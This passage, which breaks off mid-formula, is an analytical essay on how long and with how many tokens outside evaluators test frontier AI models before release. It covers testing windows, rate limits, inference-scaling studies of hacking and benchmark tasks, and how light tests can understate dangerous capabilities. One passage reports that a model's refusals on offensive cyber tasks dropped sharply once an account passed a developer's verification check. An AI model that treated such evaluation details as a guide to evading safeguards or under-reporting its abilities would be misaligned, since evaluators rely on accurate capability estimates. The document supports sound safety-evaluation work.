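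AEF-1 and the Code both assume that evaluators can do the work once they have the model. Adan and colleagues point out that many cannot. They studied three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute that depends on others for computing power can do little with 20 business days of access. A minimum number of days would mostly help groups that already have the equipment and staff.

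### American maximums

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, lets the government ask for up to 30 days of testing. An earlier version set the limit at 90 days. Neither version guaranteed testers a minimum number of days.

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so if the order counts calendar days, the longest period it asks for is about the same as what the EU Code treats as a normal minimum. The 90-day version would have allowed about three times as long.

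The order is also narrower because it covers only the federal government's access, while the EU Code covers a company's own testers and independent evaluators. Access is voluntary, so a company can refuse without breaking a rule. Officials finalised a framework for the testing in August 2026, but CBS News reported that it had not been made public, so outsiders cannot check how it applies to a model submitted two days before launch.

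Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also proposed a period of up to 30 days. A maximum protects developers from open-ended delay and lets them plan a launch. A rule could combine it with a minimum, for example by guaranteeing testers 20 business days and the company an answer by a fixed date.

### A binding minimum in finance

The EU already sets a binding minimum length for one kind of security test. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, large or otherwise important financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests, usually at least every three years. Specialists study who might attack the firm, then imitate those attackers against its live systems. The detailed rules require the active attack phase to last at least 12 weeks.

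The 12 weeks cover only the active phase, so a firm cannot count time spent on planning or on gathering intelligence about likely attackers. The AI Code leaves open whether such preparation counts. A public authority also follows the test and certifies that the firm carried it out according to the rules, so nobody has to reconstruct the timetable from the firm's report.

The rule was easier to impose on banks than it would be on AI developers. A bank's systems are already in use and keep running during the test, so a longer test does not delay a product. For an AI company, each extra week of testing before release can delay the launch by a week while competitors release their models. Testers can also return to a bank's systems in three years, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within months. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model when a later test finds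 a problem.

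## What evaluators do with the days

EU financial rules require 12 weeks for the simulated attack alone. An outside evaluator of an AI model has to fit more work into its testing period. After the developer hands over the model, the evaluator connects it to the test software, finds out what breaks, adapts the tests, runs them, reads the results and discusses a draft report with the developer.

Evaluators can do some of this work before the testing window opens. AISI designs its experiments and drafts its report before it receives a model, which leaves time for research directors and outside advisers to check them. The draft covers the tasks, the scoring and the kind of findings to expect, but not the final prompts and settings, which staff can only work out by trying them on the new model.

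Evaluators also need working test software before they start. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, researchers need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit their calls to model providers, and enough computing power, and every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch. Even replacing one part takes time. Apollo Research tried out Inspect, AISI's testing toolkit, for three months before replacing its own software with it. A new group that started building these tools on the first day of a 20-day window would probably have no results by the end.

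### Getting the model to work

Evaluators begin by setting up credentials and security. They may be handling an unreleased model without safeguards, so a stolen login could do serious damage. AISI gives each company and each testing exercise a code name, and limits sensitive information to named groups of staff.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and had Google's support. It lists seven categories of risk, including stolen credentials and persistent access, and recommends controls such as time limits on access. It found that developers restrict access because of such risks, which leaves evaluators without information they need.

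Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) likewise says evaluators should show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. An established evaluator can do this months in advance, but a newcomer may not be able to. None of these accounts states how long the security work takes. If access expires on a fixed date, each day spent on passwords and permissions leaves one less day for testing.

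Next, the evaluator connects the test software to the model. In a hacking exercise, the software picks each command out of the model's reply, runs it and sends back the output, along with a record of the earlier steps. If the software can't read the format of the model's commands, the model will fail every task regardless of its ability.

The early version of OpenAI's o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the software to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher on many of the tests.

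The fault may also be in how the provider runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its best-practice guide that software bugs or changed settings can weaken a model in ways that are hard to see in the overall score. It advises evaluators to try a few questions first and compare the results with scores reported by the developer or others. Those scores are rarely public for an unreleased model, which is one reason AISI asks developers for their internal results.

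Evaluators then do pilot runs. The guide suggests dividing the tasks into three groups: two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% of the total for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. These shares are rules of thumb and matter less when there are many tasks. Evaluators should not look at the last group while making adjustments, or they may tune the test to the questions used for the final score. The guide also recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the set-up works, since a fault in a full run wastes far more compute.

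In the o1 evaluation, staff ran preliminary tests on a development set of tasks, read the results, corrected the prompts and test environments, and then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they went back to the development set, reduced the faults and ran the full set again before preparing their report. The two institutes say they had access for a "limited period" but don't give the number of days. They expected ordinary users to find techniques they had missed, and thought a longer evaluation with more resources could reach clearer conclusions.

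### Running the tests and reading the results

The main runs are the easiest part to speed up with more machines. In the o1 evaluation, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt. That is as many as 40,000 messages per model, but the 400 attempts are independent and can run at the same time.

Within a single attempt, the model has to wait for each command's result before it chooses the next command. US AISI cut off any command in the main command-line tool after 180 seconds, so an attempt that used all 100 messages for such commands could spend five hours waiting, plus the time the model took to write. Newer tests last much longer. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took 42.6 hours, and extra machines would not have shortened it.

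People have to read the transcripts. For o1, cyber specialists from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency reviewed them and judged how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak. The network's guide tells evaluators to concentrate on failed runs and odd results, which may be refusals, misread instructions or formatting errors. A suite of 71 tasks with five runs each would produce 355 transcripts. If each took half an hour to read, one person would need about 22 working days, and five people would need four to five days.

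Language models can scan transcripts for refusals or cheating much faster than people can read them. But the guide says evaluators should check a sample of the scanner's judgements against human ones, so people still have to read some transcripts. They need to do this early, because if they find on the last day that the software was rejecting valid answers, they can report the fault but won't have time to fix it.

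Evaluators can have to return to an earlier step when they receive a new checkpoint, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that are similar enough to the one the developer will release. This would move work out of the busiest weeks, but AISI does not yet know how to define "similar enough", and evaluators would still need time with the final model to check that the results hold.

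The last steps are analysis, quality checks and the developer's review of the report. AISI reported in October 2024 that its automated tests can finish within a few days, but that the whole process, including quality checks and reporting, takes one to two weeks. The tests may therefore take less than half of the time.

Review by the developer can add several days, because someone at the company has to read the draft report, object to errors and check that it reveals no secrets. METR published its final report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three working days after it sent OpenAI the preliminary one, though METR may have used part of that time for its own revisions.

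### How much time money cannot remove

Even with fifty more testers and unlimited compute, an evaluation would take some time, because many steps need the result of the step before. The table gives a rough estimate of that time for a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra. It uses the 42.6-hour (1.8-day) median from AISI's range for each round of runs and METR's three working days for the review. The one-day figures are assumptions.

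| Step | Shortest time | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the model and check it | 1 day | Access to the model |
| Pilot runs | 1.8 days | A working connection |
| Read the pilots and fix prompts and tools | 1 day | Finished pilot runs |
| Full set of runs | 1.8 days | The fixes |
| Read the results and fix remaining faults | 1 day | Finished runs |
| Second full set of runs | 1.8 days | The second round of fixes |
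| Analyse the results and complete the draft | 1 day | Final results |
| Developer's review | 3 days | A draft |

The total is a little over 12 days. If each run took one hour instead of 42.6 hours, the total would be about seven days. Both estimates assume that staff work without a weekend break and that everything is ready before the model arrives. A new checkpoint after the second set of runs would add almost three days, because evaluators would need another set of runs and a day to read the results.

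Some of these steps can overlap. Staff can start reading the first transcripts while the slower runs continue, and the network's guide recommends debugging alongside the runs. A large team could also try ten prompts at once, although it would still have to see the results before choosing the next ten. A developer could shorten each run by serving the model faster. A very well-funded team may therefore need fewer than 12 days, but it's hard to see how two or three could be enough if the runs alone last almost two days.

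The best argument for a minimum number of days is that evaluators need time between seeing a failure and running a corrected test. A developer that gives them three days can't make up for the short schedule with a great deal of compute, and a minimum number of tokens would not guarantee that time.

However, the argument supports a smaller number than the EU Code's twenty business days. That is four weeks, and the chain in the table takes less than two. The other two weeks need another justification, such as a small team that can't read every transcript at once, late checkpoints, or tests that the evaluator still has to write. These problems are common, and some would shrink if evaluators had more money or developers sent the final model sooner.

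### How a rate limit ties days to tokens

Compute can also be the thing that makes a window too short. A developer that gives outsiders access through its own servers normally sets a rate limit, the most tokens an account may use per minute. The most tokens an evaluator can use is the rate limit multiplied by the running time:

maximum tokens = tokens per minute × minutes of running time

The 71 hacking tasks from earlier need at most 17.75 billion tokens, at five runs per task and 50 million tokens per run. Budgets this large matter because UK AISI has found that raising the cap on compute changes how capable an agent appears.

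At a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute, counted the same way as the budget, the suite would take 8,875 minutes, or 6.2 days without a break. An evaluator with only three days to run the tests could use 8.64 billion tokens, or 49% of the maximum.

The 2 million is an assumption, and the 17.75 billion is a maximum. A real evaluation would probably use fewer tokens, because a run stops when the model solves the task. If half the runs succeeded after using a tenth of their budget and the others used all of it, the suite would need about 9.8 billion tokens and take 3.4 days. A weak model would take longer to test than a strong one because it would solve fewer tasks.

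Faults increase the testing time. The two institutes that tested o1 ran their full set twice. At the same rate, running the 71 tasks twice at the maximum would take 12.3 days, or about 44% of a 20-business-day window if the machines also run at weekends.

Buying more machines doesn't help once an evaluator reaches its rate limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's new range used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or roughly 79,000 a minute. At that pace, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows about 25 runs at a time, and starting a 26th would only slow down the others.

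The developer could raise the rate limit. At about 28 million tokens a minute, all 355 runs could go at once, and a run that used its whole 50 million tokens would finish in about ten and a half hours. That could cut the running time from 6.2 days to less than half a day, but it would take up servers that the company might otherwise use for customers.

A rule that counts only days leaves the amount of testing open. Twenty business days span 28 calendar days, and machines can run through the weekends. At 2 million tokens a minute, that allows 80.6 billion tokens, enough to run the suite four and a half times. At 100,000 a minute, it allows 4 billion, less than a quarter of one run. To determine how much testing is possible, a rule would also have to set a rate limit, or require one high enough for the planned tests.

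### Why one number does not fit every evaluation

The amount of work also depends on what evaluators are trying to find out. Suppose a developer releases a minor update and an evaluator already has a working test suite, scores for the previous model and a draft report. The evaluator mainly has to connect the model, check that nothing has broken and rerun the tests. According to AISI, such a round of automated tests takes one to two weeks (5 to 10 business days), including reporting.

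Replication, in which an outsider repeats the developer's own tests, may need even less time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the outsider may repeat the whole suite when the risk is high and there are enough resources. More commonly, outsiders repeat only the tests whose results raise concerns, such as a surprising score or one just below a danger threshold. The forum represents the developers, who benefit from shorter tests, but repeating a handful of tests does take less work than inventing new ones.

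Testing for a new ability can take longer. The forum acknowledges that assessments designed by outsiders often need substantial time and resources, especially when the outsiders have to develop new techniques. Apollo faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and chose not to give a formal assessment. The network's guide is detailed but covers only existing automated tests, not how to build new ones.

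AISI tests models in three tiers, moving to the next if results are concerning or surprising. If the automated tests in the first tier suggest a relevant increase in ability, staff spend one to two weeks adapting prompts by hand, developing new attacks on the safeguards and bringing in some expert testers. If this confirms a worrying jump, they may spend several more weeks on full expert testing, perhaps including studies of whether people perform a task better with the model's help.

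If "a few days" means three days and "several weeks" means three weeks, a model that goes through all three tiers needs 23 to 28 business days of testing, not counting the final quality checks and reporting. A 20-day minimum would be at least twice what a minor update needs and still too short for the most worrying models. AISI calls the tiers a work in progress and an ideal to aim for, and its figures are two years old, so they are better evidence of how much the need can vary than of how long any one test takes now.

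Researchers at the EU's AI Office have also studied how to match effort to risk. The European Commission (2026) describes a paper in *Science* by Mougan, Morlock and colleagues that compares several types of evaluation, each in different versions, such as with more samples or more advanced techniques. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a post by a security company whose chief executive is a co-author, describes the paper's three-step test of whether an evaluation is worth the burden on the developer. The burden includes compute, development work and any disruption to the release. Such a test could justify a long delay for a model that may help make weapons and a short one for a small update. It also requires someone to judge the risk before testing has finished, which a fixed number of days avoids.

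Even with a generous minimum, evaluators will sometimes have more to test than they can manage. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice for this situation published by France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). INESIA advises evaluators to first work out which decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change what happens next. They should then begin with light tests, go deeper where those show something, and state the limitations in their report.

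In the rate-limit example, an evaluator with three days has 8.64 billion tokens and could spend them in different ways:

- All 71 tasks, with two runs each and the full 50 million tokens per run
- 34 tasks, with five runs each and the full budget
- All 71 tasks, with five runs each and only 24 million tokens per run

Under INESIA's advice, the evaluator would choose based on the decision the developer is about to make. If that decision depends on whether the model can do something older models could not, the evaluator can drop the tasks that older models solved every time and fully test the hardest 34. If the developer wants to know whether an update changed anything, running every task twice may be more useful, though it could easily miss an ability that appears in one run out of ten.

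Starting with light tests is sensible only if those tests rarely miss a dangerous ability. AISI says its automated tier has low accuracy and gives little confidence that it shows the most a model can do. AISI considers it an open scientific question whether the tier produces false reassurance. An evaluator who stops after a light test finds nothing should therefore say how light the test was, including the number of runs and the token budget, so that the developer doesn't mistake it for a full one.

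## Token minimums and how success grows with budget

Justifying AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per run as a legal minimum would require showing that testing with fewer tokens misses something and that testing with more would add little. Both depend on how success grows as a model gets more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, measured this on seven benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule).

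The study ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five of the benchmarks. TerminalBench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has changes to real software projects, and FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, of which this study used only 12. HealthBench has medical conversations that another model grades against criteria written by doctors. The fifth was Humanity's Last Exam. The study also included AISI's existing data on its hacking exercises and on The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack that five models attempted. In all, 12 models appear on at least one benchmark.

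Each model got five runs at each task, with a limit of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the software replaced the earlier part of a long run with a summary the model wrote. On the five main benchmarks, the model could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. A separate model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

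The researchers ran every experiment on these five benchmarks with two kinds of feedback. In one set of runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. They used one simple scaffold throughout and regard their results as a cautious estimate, since better tools might have used the extra tokens more effectively.

### The success curve

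For each run i, the researchers recorded a score, s_i, which is 1 if any submitted answer was right and 0 if none was. (HealthBench gives partial marks, so there s_i is the best mark.) They also recorded κ_i, the number of tokens the model had used when it first earned that score. At a budget of t tokens, the curve for that run is:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve for a whole benchmark is the average over all N runs:

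S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose a model attempts a task five times, with a limit of 10 million tokens each time. It succeeds after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and fails twice. Its success rate is then 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. Testing at a high limit therefore also shows what the success rate would have been at every lower limit, unless the model knows its limit and paces itself accordingly.

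S(t) can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. S(t) is therefore most realistic where something outside the model confirms a right answer, as when a hacker can see that an exploit has worked.

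To judge whether a curve has levelled off, the researchers calculate how fast it is still rising at the cap, the largest budget they tested:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the success rate in percent, and the top of the fraction is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.301, converts that gain to g, in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If success rises from 60% at 25 million tokens to 62% at 50 million, g is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6 points. At that rate, a budget of 500 million tokens would bring success to almost 69%.

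McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat when g is below 1 point, so a rise from 60% to 62% is far too steep. For the curve to count as flat, the last doubling of the budget must add less than about 0.3 points.

How strict this test is depends on the number of runs. In the 355 runs of AISI's hacking exercises, one success between 25 million and 50 million tokens adds 0.28 points, which gives a g of 0.94. Two such successes give a g of 1.9, so a model's curve counts as still rising if just two runs succeed in the second half of their budget. On FrontierMath, each feedback condition has only 60 runs (five on each of 12 problems), and a single late success gives a g of 5.5. One lucky run can therefore decide whether the curve has a plateau, which makes FrontierMath weak evidence of whether an individual model has plateaued.

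### What the larger budgets added

For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared success at the usual budget in published evaluations with success at their own cap. They raised some budgets much further than others, so the table also shows each gain in points per tenfold increase in budget, calculated from their figures. The last column uses the 1-point line.

| Benchmark | Usual budget per run | Cap in the study | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the cap |
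|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 | 2 of 6 with feedback, 1 of 6 without |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 | Some, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 | 0 of 6 |
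| AISI's hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | – | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | – | 3 of 5 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large enough to change a reader's conclusions about a model. They also varied widely between models, with a spread of about 11 points around the average FrontierMath gain. Newer models' training data may have included some of the public FrontierMath problems.

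The researchers say that success on the two software benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, has little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro, but on TerminalBench they raised the budget by only about a third. Over that range, success rose nearly as steeply as on FrontierMath, and the researchers list TerminalBench among the clearest cases where their cap was too low.

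The usual token budgets for the software benchmarks are also estimates, because their leaderboards limit time or turns instead of tokens. The researchers used their own runs to convert these limits into token ranges (0.9 million to 7.3 million for TerminalBench, 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro) and measured the gain from the top of each range. The gain is much larger from a lower starting point. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success on the two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

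All ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million tokens, but two late successes were enough to count as improvement, so the size of the gains is unclear. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed 50 million. The newest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

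Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, the oldest and newest of the five models, both levelled off on The Last Ones, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the steps. The growth measure is the same for both, so a tester has to look at how many steps each model completed as well as how much it improved with more tokens.

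UK AISI notes that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones is a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model AISI had tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester could have met a minimum of 10 million tokens and still recorded a failure for every one of those models.

### What changes with newer models

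Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues looked separately at how many tasks a model can solve at all (in at least two runs), how reliably it solves them, and how many tokens it needs. Most of the improvement came from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a model could solve a task of average difficulty rose by about 49 percentage points on the hacking exercises, about 63 on FrontierMath, and less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro.

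Fixed budgets are becoming more misleading. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off at smaller budgets, while later models mostly kept improving. A test that stopped at a small budget would have been nearly adequate for the older models but would have underrated the later ones, making progress between the two generations look smaller than it was.

Newer models often need fewer tokens than older ones to solve the same tasks. On the 27 hacking exercises that every model could solve, the researchers' estimates imply that the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. They also found savings on both software benchmarks and HealthBench, but not on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath had too few shared problems to compare. A minimum token budget set for a fixed list of old tasks would therefore become more generous for those tasks over time, but too small for the harder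 tasks that newer models can attempt. Those harder tasks matter most for finding out whether a model has gained a dangerous ability.

### Spending the same tokens differently

Two testers can both allow 10 million tokens per run and get quite different scores, partly because they may let models submit different numbers of answers. When models could submit more than one answer, success rose on all five main benchmarks, by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, about 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Published evaluations that specify a limit on answers nearly always allow only one.

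Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further attempts added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions because a model could have used the feedback to guess the answer. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer quickly learns whether the attack worked, but someone relying on a model for expert advice may not learn whether the advice was right until much later, if at all.

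Many runs ended well before their token limit. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92–100% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. A higher limit would not have helped those runs unless the tester also changed the stopping rule or the prompt. But on TerminalBench, more than a third of the unsolved runs used up all their tokens.

The tester can also split the tokens across several runs. The researchers compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded.

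| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Ten short runs beat one long run on every benchmark, but on the bottom three only when the token total was close to the cap. With a smaller total, each short run ended before the model had made progress. Humanity's Last Exam consists of self-contained questions, so ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of only about 219,000 tokens.

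A high minimum per run could therefore make some tests worse. If a tester has 5 million tokens for each question of Humanity's Last Exam, a rule that required all of them to go into one run would lower the measured success from about 61% to 42%. For newer models the advantage of short runs is smaller. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run. The researchers did not make this comparison on the hacking benchmarks, where a mistaken choice could hide a dangerous ability. (How many runs a test needs is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

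### Tests where more tokens bought little

Government institutes in the international network got a very different result when they tested two openly released models, called Model E and Model F, on hacking tasks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia used two public sets of capture-the-flag exercises. InterCode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder, professional-level tasks. Each model had ten runs per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes repeated the tests with a limit of 5 million, except for Model F on Cybench, and calculated the results that lower limits would have given.

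Both models had almost stopped improving before 1 million tokens. Model F solved more than half of the InterCode tasks with just 125,000 tokens. On Cybench, both models had low success rates at every budget, averaging about 10% for Model E and 8% for Model F. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no further successes.

The share of runs that hit a token limit is a poor sign of whether the limit matters, and the slope of the success curve is a better one. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the limit hardly helped. The transcripts suggest this was because it repeated itself. In 55% of its runs, Model E at some point repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. Model F instead gave up in about 40% of its failed runs.

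Other failures came from the tests themselves. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode runs and 13% of Model E's. A wrong file name in one task description caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have found ways around most of these faults, but a weaker model can't make up for them with more tokens.

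The exercise doesn't contradict AISI's study, because the two models got stuck early and were much weaker than the ones McFadyen and colleagues tested. Results on Cybench are different with stronger models, as Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found in *Beyond Success Rate*. They gave agents a budget in dollars, with a limit of $2.10 for most runs. To see what the later spending had achieved, they replayed the finished runs and counted any that had cost more than $0.80 as failures. For defence, they used an old security competition in which the agent searches a company's logs to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware attack.

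| Model | Gain on attack tasks above $0.80, in points | Gain on defence tasks above $0.80, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +18.8 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | +10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 | +4.0 |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack improves with extra spending, while defence depends more on choosing the right searches. The figures support this only loosely. DeepSeek v4 Pro's zero gain on attack from spending above $0.80 per task is uninformative, because that run was capped at $0.75. The other three models gained an average of 10.6 points on attack and 3.2 on defence. But GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, partly because it had already solved 91.5% of the attack tasks for less than $0.80 each.

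The best evidence for a plateau on defence comes from DeepSeek v4 Flash, which the researchers actually ran at two spending limits. When the limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, the agent made 11% more tool calls and its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, with a margin of error on the change from about −5 to +7 points. The researchers attribute the small gain to the agent often spending the extra money on more searches after it had already missed the crucial evidence.

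The defence curve may also be flat because models remember the answers. The competition material is public and dates from 2017. Without any tools or access to the logs, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Answering from memory takes almost no tokens, so a larger budget could appear useless on these questions even if it helped in real investigations. The study has only 31 questions, which is too few to justify a lower minimum for defence tasks.

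Refusals mattered more than the budget for some models. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. After the researchers' account passed a verification check at OpenAI, Sol's success rate on the attack tasks rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although the researchers caution that other things may have changed between the runs.

### Choosing a number

If a regulator required at least 10 million tokens per run in every test, the minimum would be far more than some tests need and too little for others. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million, and no model finished The Last Ones with less than about 30 million. Most successful SWE-Bench Pro runs finish within 16 million tokens, but stopping at 10 million might cut some of them short.

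A minimum that is too high wastes less than these ratios suggest, because a run ends when the model solves the task or, in AISI's study, starts to repeat itself. Most HealthBench runs would therefore use a tiny part of their allowance. The waste comes from models that keep going without making progress. Model E failed about 90% of its 400 Cybench runs, and about 290 of those failed runs (81%) hit the limit. Giving each of the 290 another 2.5 million tokens would add about 700 million tokens, which would take about six hours at the 2 million tokens a minute assumed in the earlier example.

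If the minimum is too low, a tester can follow the rule and still report that a model can't do a task when it only needed more tokens. Setting the minimum too low is more dangerous than setting it too high, so a regulator who had to choose a single number should choose a high one. Separate minimums for each kind of test would make more sense, with tens of millions of tokens for long hacking tasks and far fewer for questions that a model answers without tools.

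A token minimum would have to specify which tokens count as well as how many, because some limits cover only what the model writes and others cover everything it reads and writes. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same work. In Kassianik and colleagues' defence tasks, Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used. Allowing several attempts can add 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, so a minimum that doesn't set how many attempts are allowed leaves a large part of the score up to the tester.

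Regulators would also need test reports to state the token budget, and most don't. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. The sources were mostly developers' announcements, system cards, papers and leaderboards.

### How a token minimum ages

A reasonable token budget can quickly become a small one. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, allowed 100,000 tokens per run in March 2025 and 1 million by November, according to the same list of sources. In AISI's study, the newer models were mostly still improving at 10 million tokens. A minimum based on normal practice in March 2025 would have been a hundredth of the budget at which those models were still improving a year later.

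Hacking tests have moved in the same direction. AISI's limit of 50 million tokens was generous for models released up to April 2026, but by December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range used more than that. This is partly because the range is much harder than the capture-the-flag exercises, but testers need harder tests because newer models have mastered the old ones.

AISI still uses a small limit of 2.5 million tokens per model to track how long a cyber task models can complete reliably. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI keeps this limit so that results remain comparable, and that success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate that length. AISI reports that even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which would take a person up to 12 hours. Making this test more informative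 would require longer tasks rather than more tokens.

A minimum of 50 million tokens for all cyber tests would therefore ruin a useful measure of progress. A better rule would apply the minimum only when a developer relies on a failed test to claim that a model lacks an ability. Tests that compare models could keep the budget used for earlier models.

Regulators could revise the minimum every year, but that is slow compared with a tenfold change in eight months. They could also tie it to the test, for example by requiring several times as many tokens as the best earlier model needed for its longest successful run. This minimum would rise as models improve, but it would not help with a task that no model has solved yet.

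### What the nearest proposals ask for

The EU Code does not specify a number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity, but AISI does not set a required number.

McFadyen and colleagues don't recommend a minimum budget either. They want evaluators to publish success over a range of budgets instead of a single score, which would let readers see whether success was still rising at the largest budget. They also want evaluators to state the rules on answers and feedback, and to compare models at matching budgets within a large range.

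Seah and colleagues come closest to proposing a minimum. They suggest setting the token limit past the point of diminishing returns, which evaluators would find before the real test by running a comparable model on the same tasks at different limits. The minimum would then be based on evidence about the particular test rather than on a regulation that may be two years old. It would also be easy to check, since evaluators could publish the curve from the trial runs alongside the results.

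A comparable model is hard to find because the model most in need of testing is usually more capable than anything before it. Evaluators who ran Model E on Cybench would see no reason to go beyond 2.5 million tokens. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that a limit found this way may be too low for more capable models. AISI's results on FrontierMath show that a tester who set the limit for GPT-5.4 where GPT-5 levelled off would have stopped too soon. The trial curve can supply a starting limit, but the tester has to check whether the new model's success rate is still rising at that limit.

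## Compute minimums, repeated runs and attackers' budgets

A tester can let every run reach 50 million tokens and still learn little, by testing only a few tasks or trying each one once. A minimum on total compute counts everything the tester spends:

total tokens = (tasks × runs per task × tokens per run) + tokens spent on trial runs

More tasks cover more kinds of ability, and more runs per task catch rare successes. A minimum per run doesn't count the trial runs that testers use to improve prompts and tools, though these can help more than repeating the task. Suppose a model solves a task in 0.2% of runs with the tester's first prompt and in 20% with a better one. With the first prompt, 300 runs have only a 45% chance of at least one success. A tester who uses 200 runs to find the better prompt and 20 more to apply it has a 99% chance, with fewer tokens.

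### What repeated failure shows

If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen only failures can ask how large p could be before such a streak becomes implausible. If "implausible" means a chance below 5%, the highest success rate that still fits the results is:

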